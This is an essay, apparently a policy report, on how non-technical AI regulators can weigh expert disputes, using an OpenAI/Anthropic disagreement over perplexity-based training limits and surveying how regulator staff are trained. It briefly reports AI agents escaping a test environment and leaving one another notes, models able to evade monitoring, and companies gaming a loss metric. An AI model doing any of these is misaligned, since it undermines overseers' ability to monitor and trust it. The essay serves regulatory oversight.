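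Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability to do the work of a field *contributory expertise*. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to understand and discuss that work well, which people gain through long conversation with those who do it. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) point out that scientists already depend on it when they sit on review committees or join projects with people from other disciplines. People who want to train existing officials hope to give them something like it.

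In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016), who is not a physicist, describes how he tested his own understanding of the field. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and the other two picked him as the real physicist.

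None of the judges identified Collins correctly, but they had only seven written answers to go on, and he was cautious about the result in a Scientific American interview, *Scientists Know Better Than You*. The test also required him to explain things, whereas a regulator more often has to notice a mistake in someone else's written explanation, which the writer may be trying to hide.

A second test, in 2015, came closer to this because Collins marked other people's answers as well as writing his own. A physicist set eight new questions, such as why engineers might build a detector underground. Each answer earned between one and four points, for a maximum of 32.

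| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Average marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

The physicists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. They rated the astronomers and astrophysicists only slightly above the social scientists, although the astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and one had sat on review committees that dealt with the subject. If AI is similar, a good software engineer who has never tested a model may be only slightly better than a lawyer at reading a system card. In the right-hand column, markers who were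 new to the subject gave everyone about the same score, so they could not tell the experts from the amateurs.

Collins could tell them apart, but he gave himself more points than he gave the physicists. He thought they had all got the question about building underground wrong. He believed the main reason to build there was that wind changes the density of the air, which pulls very slightly on the detector's mirrors. Physicists had thought so too a decade earlier, but they had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had missed the change because he was by then attending only about one meeting a year.

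These tests are small and Collins ran them himself, but his account of the mistake is believable because it went against his own interest. He did not realize that his knowledge was out of date. AI changes faster than detector physics, so an official who learned in early 2024 that nearly all the computation for a model goes into pre-training would have been out of date within a year.

Collins also lost some of his knowledge of whom to take seriously in the field. He could fill the gaps in his physics with a few phone calls, but this knowledge takes years to acquire. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist whose colleagues had stopped trusting him after his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper that looked like a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Physicists knew to ignore Weber, but an outsider could not have learned that from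 the paper, and almost 20 years later it still got past the screening software of a website where physicists post their work. When Collins followed the first real detection in 2015, he recognised only about 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days, and he estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

Getting so close to a field has a drawback, at least for a regulator. Collins wrote that he came to like the physicists and their project. That did no harm to his work as a sociologist, but an official who learns about AI over dinner with developers' staff will probably absorb some of their outlook along with their vocabulary, which is one way regulatory capture begins.

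### Goldman's novice

Most officials will never spend ten years at AI conferences. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what people in their position can do when two experts disagree and there is no time to become a third. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that people who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have good grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He listed five places to look for them:

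- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
- whether other experts agree
- what third parties think of the two experts, including the qualifications they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman also distinguished *esoteric* statements, which only experts can check, from *exoteric* ones, which anyone can check. An expert's case usually contains both, and a novice should begin by sorting them.

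### OpenAI, Anthropic and perplexity

A dispute that began in November 2026 is a good test of the method, because an official might soon have to take a side. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a yardstick that AI companies could use to agree limits on how far to push their models. It is called *perplexity*, and it measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives every possible next token a probability. To get the score, a tester looks at the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and averages over a long text that was not in the training data:

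**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)**

Researchers also call this number the *loss*. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. A model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

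*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI progress comes mostly from better prediction, so perplexity should track general ability better than separate tests do. Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the White House accord in which companies agreed to set safety standards. The Super Intelligence Force builds on that accord.

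On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit, which are summarised in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. Third, a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

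Suppose a federal official without technical training has to advise on whether a standard should include a perplexity limit.

### The arguments

Unusually, a novice can check most of Kaplan's first objection. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of overall ability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

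The losses in this argument are for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would presumably have objected if Kaplan had got them wrong. The ability scores need more care, because 凤凰网 describes them as Anthropic's internal scores, while Kaplan's article refers to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The official can look up the same models on Epoch's public list to check whether the ranking holds.

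The official can also see that Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the coverage suggests, since neither wants a limit on perplexity alone. The headline of *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) has Anthropic saying that "OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work". But Pachocki had asked for perplexity *and other measurements*, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that the long reasoning a model does before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity. Kaplan wrote that a complete scheme would have to mitigate the drawbacks.

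Goldman thought novices could also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other can't reply, the first probably knows more. He warned against giving much weight to quickness and polish, which a good debater can have without expertise. In this case, Pachocki has had only a few days to reply, so his silence means very little.

Non-experts can check another argument about perplexity with simple arithmetic. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 1.00. If the other splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.77, so only the second company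 would have crossed a limit of 0.8. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens solves this problem, but Faisal reports that each company also measures loss on its own choice of text. A fair comparison would need a common text that no company had trained on, perhaps one that a regulator kept secret.

### Agreement from other experts

Counting supporters is tempting, but Goldman showed with a little probability theory that it can mislead. An official who hears an expert endorse a claim should update like this:

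**new odds = old odds × (chance of endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of endorsement if it is false)**

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so an official who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the claim is true. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view through independent work, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert simply repeats whatever the first one thinks, she will endorse the claim once the first has, whether or not it is true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many people repeat it.

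Even someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time adds no evidence for her claim if he is just as likely to go along when she is wrong as when she is right.

Davidmanheim noticed that accounts friendly to OpenAI very quickly supported the proposal on social media. An official should treat most of these endorsements as a single endorsement from OpenAI, and give more weight to support from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track". A colleague of hers, speaking personally, thought it was a much better measure than computation but wasn't sure it was the right one to use for limits.

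Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning has better support than that, because several people made it before he did. Zach Stein-Perlman made it in a comment on Davidmanheim's post the day the proposal appeared, and Mowshowitz wrote a week later that perplexity leaves out "at least half the picture". Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around pre-training would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their models. None of them can have been repeating Kaplan, though they may have drawn on the same sources.

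A new test of a disputed claim is more useful than another opinion about it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones scored higher, and scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (the plausible range was 35% to 75%). So a cap on perplexity might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap forced companies to put all their effort into other methods. The result supports Kaplan, since much of the progress would continue under a cap, but it also suggests that a cap would slow progress somewhat.

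### Qualifications, interests and track records

Third parties are little help in choosing between the chief scientists of two leading AI companies, because both are obviously qualified. Qualifications are more useful for ruling out people such as a consultant who offers to explain perplexity but has never trained or tested a model.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies nonprofits paid for reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those drug companies paid for. Both sides of the perplexity dispute have commercial interests. Counting loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, so OpenAI would gain from a careless version of its own rule, and Anthropic has a reason to resist. OpenAI's staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal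 and that adjusting for tokens was easy.

Each company also disclosed something against its interests, which makes it more believable on that point. OpenAI published figures that competitors can use to judge where it stands. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on only pre-training would not have affected those environments, so he was pointing out a loophole his own company could have used.

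An official who only compares the two companies will miss an interest they share, since both presumably prefer limits that AI companies design for themselves. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, and Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Goldman worried about biases that run through a whole field, because they make agreement between rivals weaker evidence than it seems. A novice who tries to choose between two experts is assuming that one of them is right.

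Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. His example was a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can say today whether it will happen, but on the day anyone in the city can see whether it does. An expert who keeps making such predictions and keeps being right must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it.

Perplexity has almost no track record of predicting new abilities. Pachocki matched loss figures to abilities after the abilities had appeared, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would arrive at which score. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test, because he wrote that he didn't know what the new abilities would be. Caputo was right that companies were turning to other methods, but the "wall" that pre-training seemed to be hitting didn't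 last. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing almost no improvement in pre-training from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a huge leap by GPT-6.2.

A regulator could start building a record now of how well companies forecast their models' test scores. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The regulator could ask each company to write down, when pre-training ends, what the finished model will score on a few public tests, and compare the forecasts with the results on release day. Building the record would take several releases, which is too slow for a standard due in a few months but would help with the next one.

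### How far a careful official gets

After a few days' work, the official could advise against making perplexity the only limit and point out that neither company is asking for that. Any perplexity figures that companies report should be calculated per word on the same text and come with a separate measure of the finished model. The official could defend this advice in a meeting without bluffing.

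Considering people's motives cannot settle questions that need technical work. Kaplan and Stein-Perlman think a company could easily worsen its loss without weakening its model. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a particular text. A specialist could test this on some small models. Whether reinforcement learning is the riskier path is a harder question, and Kaplan's evidence about flawed environments comes from inside his own company. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

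### Objections to Goldman

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, one of many critiques of *Experts*, argues that cues like these won't reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement. Assessing the issue oneself doesn't solve the problem either, because experts start with far more knowledge. The perplexity dispute partly supports this. Most of the official's progress came from checking an argument and finding an independent test, while credentials and motives mainly suggested what to ask next. But the official happened to be able to check the argument, which won't be possible in many disputes.

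Collins's second test also suggests that novices struggle to judge technical answers, since the social scientists who were new to gravitational waves scored everyone alike. But they had only the written answers, which are one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Nobody told them what other physicists thought of the people answering, or who had been right before.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that finding the better expert gets a novice much closer to the truth. He cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or than chance. If he is right, officials should give little weight to forecasts, such as Pachocki's about the next range of scores or Kaplan's about where companies would shift their effort. The objection seems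 much weaker for measured results, such as o3 scoring higher than GPT-4.5, because reporting them doesn't require good judgement under uncertainty.

Goldman described his conclusion as mixed. He noted that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's record. Some regulators are in a better position than the novices he considered, because they can demand documents, order tests, and keep independent experts on call.

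### A second opinion on call

The EU has set up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the AI Office. The Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms, and they must be independent of AI developers. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser on its staff and an advisory forum that includes companies, universities and campaign groups. An official who wants an independent opinion should go to the panel, since the forum's job is to represent the people the rules affect.

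The panel can also, on its own initiative, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs among the most advanced but has not been classified that way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that an alert is one of the grounds on which the office can open its own evaluation of a model. The office can then appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, and its access to the model can include the source code. A company that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as for other breaches, 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

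A panel member who spots a dangerous ability in a model on sale can raise an alarm without being asked. This power matters because a panel that only answered questions would not have helped in a case like General Motors' ignition switches, where the regulator didn't know what to ask. But members mostly have only public information, unless the Commission requests more from a company on their behalf. They would have had little chance of hearing about the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another in May 2026.

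Christoph also thinks that few independent people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. If panel members read the same few researchers, only a handful of their 60 opinions may be independent. The AI Office could reduce this problem by collecting each member's view in writing before the panel discusses a question.

Drug regulators have used outside panels for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks advisory committees of doctors, statisticians and other specialists about difficult drugs before deciding whether to approve them, usually in public meetings. The company and the FDA's reviewers each present their analysis of the evidence, and the committee votes on specific questions. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of the 11 voting members said that its one favourable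 trial could not serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June on the different ground that it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and three committee members resigned.

The committee didn't change the outcome, but its public vote let people with no medical training see that the FDA had gone against its advisers and ask why. The AI Act doesn't require hearings like these. The FDA's system also depends on reviewers who can analyse a trial themselves and turn their doubts into a question that outsiders can vote on. A committee asked "Is this model safe?" would probably have a long discussion but reach few conclusions.

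### Who needs to know what

The people in an office don't all need the same knowledge. In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 jobs enforcing the AI Act in 2027. Its notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), divides the work among technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Technology specialists and legal officers work together in teams on each case.

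The head of the office, who isn't one of these recruits, mostly needs a sense of what Goldman describes, namely what each kind of evidence can support and whether advisers who agree reached their views separately. In the perplexity case, the head should know that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning and that both companies accept this, but can leave the formula to others.

The case lead needs interactional expertise, because they must notice when a company's engineer has answered a slightly different question from the one the office asked. Goldman's weaker sense of "expert" fits the job. It covers someone who knows the evidence in a field and which people hold which views, but may not be able to say who is right. The Commission has no separate profile for case leads. The closest is a type of technology specialist who manages complex AI projects, though an experienced lawyer could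 learn the role.

The Commission requires legal officers to have a law degree, two or three years of relevant experience and knowledge of the legal problems AI raises, but not technical knowledge. They need some, at least enough to write precise requests. A lawyer who asked for "the model's loss" could receive a correct but useless number. A better request would name the text on which to measure the loss, say whether to report it per token or per word, and ask for the finished model's scores as well.

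Operations specialists and paralegals will often see the first sign of trouble. The Commission wants operations specialists to sort incoming messages and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines, and paralegals to do a first review of evidence. It treats knowledge of AI as an advantage in both jobs but doesn't require it. That is reasonable for most of the work, but staff at this level made some of the mistakes in the ignition switch case. A one-page list of warning signs to look for in system cards and incident reports would help them.

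Technology specialists need contributory expertise. The case of Collins's astronomers suggests that expertise in a neighbouring field may not be enough. The Commission lists ten kinds of specialist and accepts people who cover more than one.

| Kind of specialist | A question to bring to them |
|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Could a company worsen its loss without weakening its model? |
| AI software engineering | Can the office run the company's test again and get the same result? |
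| Sociotechnical research, including experiments and surveys | What happens to public opinion if millions of people use a persuasive model? |
| AI security | How did OpenAI's agents get out of their test environment? |
| AI safety | Did the company's testers bring out everything the model could do? |
| Technical project management | Can the office finish its own tests before it has to decide? |
| AI audit and compliance | Did the company follow its own safety framework? |
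| Particular risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Would a model that passes this biology test really help someone make a weapon? |
| AI infrastructure | Does the reported computation fit the number of chips and how long they ran? |
| Forecasting and quantitative analysis | How many models will pass the threshold next year? |

At least three of these people would work on the unsettled parts of the perplexity dispute. A machine learning specialist could test whether companies can game the measure, a safety specialist could examine Anthropic's evidence about flawed training environments, and a forecaster could estimate how soon companies would reach a limit of 0.70. The case lead would have to recognize these as separate questions, and send back the estimate if the forecaster had assumed that no company would game the measure.

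## How far can existing staff be trained?

New York's DIGIT may hire engineers later, but for now it has to work mostly with people who know the law and the state's companies better than they know AI. Many regulators are in the same position. Some people think training existing staff is a better long-term plan than hiring engineers.

### Two views of training

The argument for training existing staff is that regulating takes a long time to learn. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that AI regulators need to understand how the companies and industries they oversee operate, as well as how the technology works. Even developers are still discovering what their models can do, so officials often have to make decisions without reliable estimates of how likely different outcomes are, and she thinks the judgement to do this comes from experience. A supervisor with ten years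 in banking has probably met companies that answered a narrower question than the one they were asked. A newly hired engineer would have to learn to notice that, and learn the law as well.

In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes say agencies' knowledge of their own fields is valuable and should be kept, but they also want agencies to employ more engineers to work beside the lawyers. Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, works there.

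One objection to relying on training is that AI changes within months. A course written in May 2026 would have badly misled officials by December, when AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened network on every attempt. The objection applies mainly to facts about what particular models can do. The arithmetic showing how little 50 failed attempts prove won't go out of date, and neither will the question of whether the safeguards were on. A good course would spend most of its time on this material and leave the latest scores to a monthly briefing.

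A short course may also give people confidence without judgement, which is harder to fix. An official who knows she can't read a system card will ask someone who can, but after two days of lectures she may stop asking. Even Harry Collins failed to notice when his knowledge of physics went out of date. A course that doesn't teach people when to ask for help could leave an office worse off.

### The nuclear regulators' method

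The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that promotes the safe use of nuclear technology, has probably the fullest method for deciding which officials need to learn what. Its *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* (2013) draws partly on a survey of 20 regulators. It defines competence as the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs for a particular job, and divides competence into four groups. The right-hand column below adapts these groups to AI.

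| Group | In a nuclear regulator | In an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Nuclear law, the regulator's powers, its policies and rules | The RAISE Act or the AI Act, and what the office can demand |
| Technical disciplines | From basic physics to the analysis of severe accidents | From simple statistics to reading an agent's logs |
| Regulatory practice | Reviewing documents, licensing, inspecting, enforcing, writing rules | Much the same, but without licensing |
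| Personal skills | Analysis, communication, teamwork, leadership, commitment to safety | The same |

Each competence has three levels. *Basic* means general competence in the area, *medium* is enough for routine cases, and *high* is for difficult cases or for setting the regulator's strategy.

The IAEA doesn't expect all staff to have specialised technical knowledge. It lists no specific technical competence for licensing and enforcement, though it assumes that staff have a baseline of technical skill. Reviewing a company's safety documents requires technical knowledge ranging from basic to specialised. Noticing during the review that the regulator needs more information requires the same range, though this task might seem purely administrative. The ignition switch case is consistent with this, because nobody at the car safety agency knew there was a question to ask.

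The IAEA holds that inspectors need technical knowledge to interview staff, make observations and examine records, but not to judge how serious their findings are. That seems too optimistic for AI, because the seriousness of an incident often depends on whether the model could do the same thing again in a different way.

A regulator carries out a *gap analysis* to find out what its staff lack. Managers list the regulator's tasks and decide which competences each one needs, and at what level. Staff then rate themselves, and managers review the ratings and discuss any differences with them, according to training slides from the IAEA. The gap is the difference between the level a job needs and the level the person has. Managers rank the gaps by their importance to the regulator's work and to safety, then fill them by training people, reassigning tasks, recruiting or paying for outside help.

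### A five-person AI unit

A hypothetical state agency sets up an AI unit with five of its own staff: a head who used to supervise banks, a lawyer, a case officer who investigated consumer fraud, an incident officer from emergency planning, and an analyst trained in economics. The table rates competence as 1 (basic), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), with 0 added for none. The first number in each cell is the level the job needs and the second is the level the person has, so "2 / 0" is a gap of two levels. The numbers are invented.

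| Competence | Head | Lawyer | Case officer | Incident officer | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law and the unit's powers | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| How developers build and update models | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Reading test results | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Reading agents' logs | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Questioning companies and checking answers | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
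| Analysing evidence and explaining it | 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

The gaps total 24 levels, 20 of them in the three technical rows. This total is a poor guide to how hard the gaps are to fill, because moving from none to basic is much easier than moving from medium to high.

The unit can narrow one gap without training. The case officer is better at questioning companies than his job requires, so he can sit in when the incident officer, who is weaker at it, interviews a developer. Six of the technical gaps are in subjects where staff need only basic knowledge, and a course of a few days based on real system cards and incident reports would probably close them.

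Reaching a medium level takes longer. The case officer has to learn how developers build models and how to read their tests well enough for routine cases, which is roughly what Collins called interactional expertise. He would need months of practice on real documents, with someone correcting him. The analyst already understands statistics, so she might reach a high level in reading test results after a year or two of working alongside people who run such tests.

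The incident officer's gap in reading logs is the largest, and training is unlikely to close it because he has no technical background and the unit needs the skill as soon as the first report arrives. The unit could lower his target to medium and recruit a specialist, or keep one on call, for the rest. The IAEA warns that a regulator that uses outside help must still be a "knowledgeable customer", able to specify the work, supervise it and review the result. A medium level might be enough for that.

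The method's weak point is self-rating. People who know little about a subject often can't tell how little they know, and a head of unit who scores 0 on test results can't correct an analyst who rates herself too highly. It would be safer to give each person an old system card with known flaws and count how many they find.

### How long bank examiners train

Thorough training can take years, as it does for American bank examiners. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and examines banks, trains new examiners for three years, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). In 2024 the training took about four years, according to regreport.info's *Report finds workplace environment in wake of sexual harassment charges* (2024). Bank Director's *FDIC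 staffing shortages could impact banks* reports that the FDIC spent about $400,000 on each examiner under the four-year programme.

Examiners at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, usually need three or more years to earn the commission that marks them as fully qualified. They take courses, work on real examinations under experienced colleagues, and pass a final test. *The Federal Reserve's Approach to Examination Staff Training* (Schmeling, 2019) emphasizes the supervised work, because seeing many different banks teaches examiners to judge each one on its own facts. Training continues after the commission, with webinars that quickly update staff when the industry or the rules change.

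The length of these programmes is an argument both for and against training existing staff. If it takes three years to learn to examine a bank, an agency would be foolish to lose people who already can. But an AI office can't wait three years for its staff to qualify. An official who started such a programme at the end of 2023, before reinforcement learning changed how developers use their computing power, would only be finishing now.

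Agencies short of qualified staff are tempted to rush training. In 2017 the inspector general of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which examines lenders, found that managers may have pushed examiners through parts of their commissioning programme before they were ready, because the bureau needed more qualified staff (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB Watchdog*, 2017). DIGIT will be under similar pressure to train staff quickly from its first day.

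Trained people also leave. Examiners with two years of FDIC training had a turnover rate of 15.4%, compared with 4.3% for other FDIC employees with the same length of service. In 2025 the agency's staff fell from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000 after the federal government offered employees incentives to resign or retire early. AI companies pay far more than regulators, so officials who learn to read model tests well may be especially likely to leave.

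Trainee bank examiners can visit dozens of small banks before they examine a large one. Trainee AI regulators can't do the same, because there are only a few frontier developers and none is simple enough for a beginner to practise on. Past cases may be the best substitute. Companies have published many system cards, and the Hugging Face intrusion is unusually well documented, so a trainee could read the evidence available on 8 July 2026, decide what to ask OpenAI, and then find out what happened next.

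### What governments have tried for AI

The UK government commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), which drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. It found that many regulators were at an early stage with AI and faced the same obstacles, including limited knowledge and skills, tight budgets and difficulty attracting and keeping talent. It proposed a shared hub to provide training and pool expertise, so that each regulator didn't have to build its own. It also distinguished regulating AI from regulators' own use of AI.

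The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced £10 million in February 2024 to "prepare and upskill regulators". When asked how much the government had allocated, a minister replied that officials were still designing the mechanism and expected to launch the fund that summer, according to an answer reprinted by the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament. A general election in July brought in a new government.

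The next substantial announcement came in September 2025, when the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* promised £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability, to get new products to market faster. By October the sum had risen to £3.6 million, in an AI Capability Fund run by the Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps regulators deal with new technology. It is unclear whether this money was part of the £10 million.

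The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) listed no staff courses among the projects. The Civil Aviation Authority would use AI to analyse air accident reports, and the energy regulator would build a tool to speed up funding for infrastructure. Funding for AI tools seems to have replaced the money announced for teaching officials about AI. The institute's interviewees thought the two were connected, and people probably do learn something about a technology by using it. But using a tool that summarises accident reports won't teach anyone how to question a developer's tests. The project closest to the original aim would have the nuclear regulator supervise trials of AI in nuclear installations.

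Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Even the full £10 million, split equally, would have given each about £770,000, enough to train only two or three bank examiners at the FDIC's cost. The chair of the equality regulator told Parliament in February 2026 that resources were the greatest hurdle to regulating AI, because her budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. A week earlier, ministers had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI and to report on progress every year (DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026)).

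Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state's AI authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, as well as data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws. These national authorities mostly oversee AI products such as recruitment software, while the AI Office in Brussels oversees the most advanced models. Member states must review their needs every year. But the article doesn't define "in-depth", so a country could meet the requirement by hiring, by training or by overstating what its current staff know.

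National authorities can also learn from *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act requires member states to provide them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) notes that earlier sandboxes for financial technology gave regulators useful evidence about new products, but took a lot of staff time and helped only a few firms. Researchers have done little to measure the effects of sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a similar service, in which its staff and a technical partner, Advai, help firms test AI, and it expects the work to improve its own understanding too. For frontier models, the closest equivalent is probably the AI Office's compliance dialogues with developers, where the lawyers can watch the technology specialists at work.

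### Does training find more problems?

The best evidence that training helps inspectors comes from factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Teams with less training or less experience reported fewer violations. This wasn't an experiment, so trained auditors may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Factory auditors also look for known problems, such as blocked fire exits, whereas an AI official may face a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The finding is still encouraging because it is based on what auditors reported, not on what they thought of their training.

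Regulators rarely measure their own training this way. In 2007 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the FDIC judge its main staffing programmes by their outcomes, and the FDIC generally agreed. After the Madoff scandal, the SEC set a target for the share of examiners with a professional certificate, which measures how many people passed a course but not whether they catch more fraud. The IAEA lists five sources of feedback on training: trainees' views of the course, trainees' views of their own improvement, trainers, line managers, and outsiders such as regulated companies. Most of these are opinions, and a company may have reasons to praise an inspector who misses problems.

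The British announcements on AI give sums of money and numbers of projects, but not how many officials attended a course. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether AI training makes regulators better at their jobs. Evaluating AI training would not be new to the government, which commissioned a formal evaluation of a £7.4 million scheme that helped small firms pay for it (*Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund*).

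A regulator could evaluate a training course at little cost. It would choose half of its officials at random to take the course first, then give everyone the same ten system cards, some with planted flaws, such as a test that was run with the safeguards on or a percentage without a sample size. Comparing how many flaws each group found and how many false alarms it raised would show whether the course had worked. Asking officials how sure they were of each answer would show whether the course had made them overconfident, and repeating the exercise six months later would show how much they remembered. An office with five officials is too small to get a clear result alone, but New York, California and the AI Office could run the test together.

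### AI tools as assistants

Regulators are also giving their staff AI tools, partly because they can't hire enough people. The FCA oversees about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more for money laundering (PYMNTS, *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, 2026). It is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to signs of market abuse, in data that grow by a billion rows a day, and plans to use AI to sort the information that firms send in. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has suggested that agents could help review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists still make the difficult judgements (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). Financial regulators elsewhere use AI to monitor firms' communications and exposure to losses (Davis, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, 2026).

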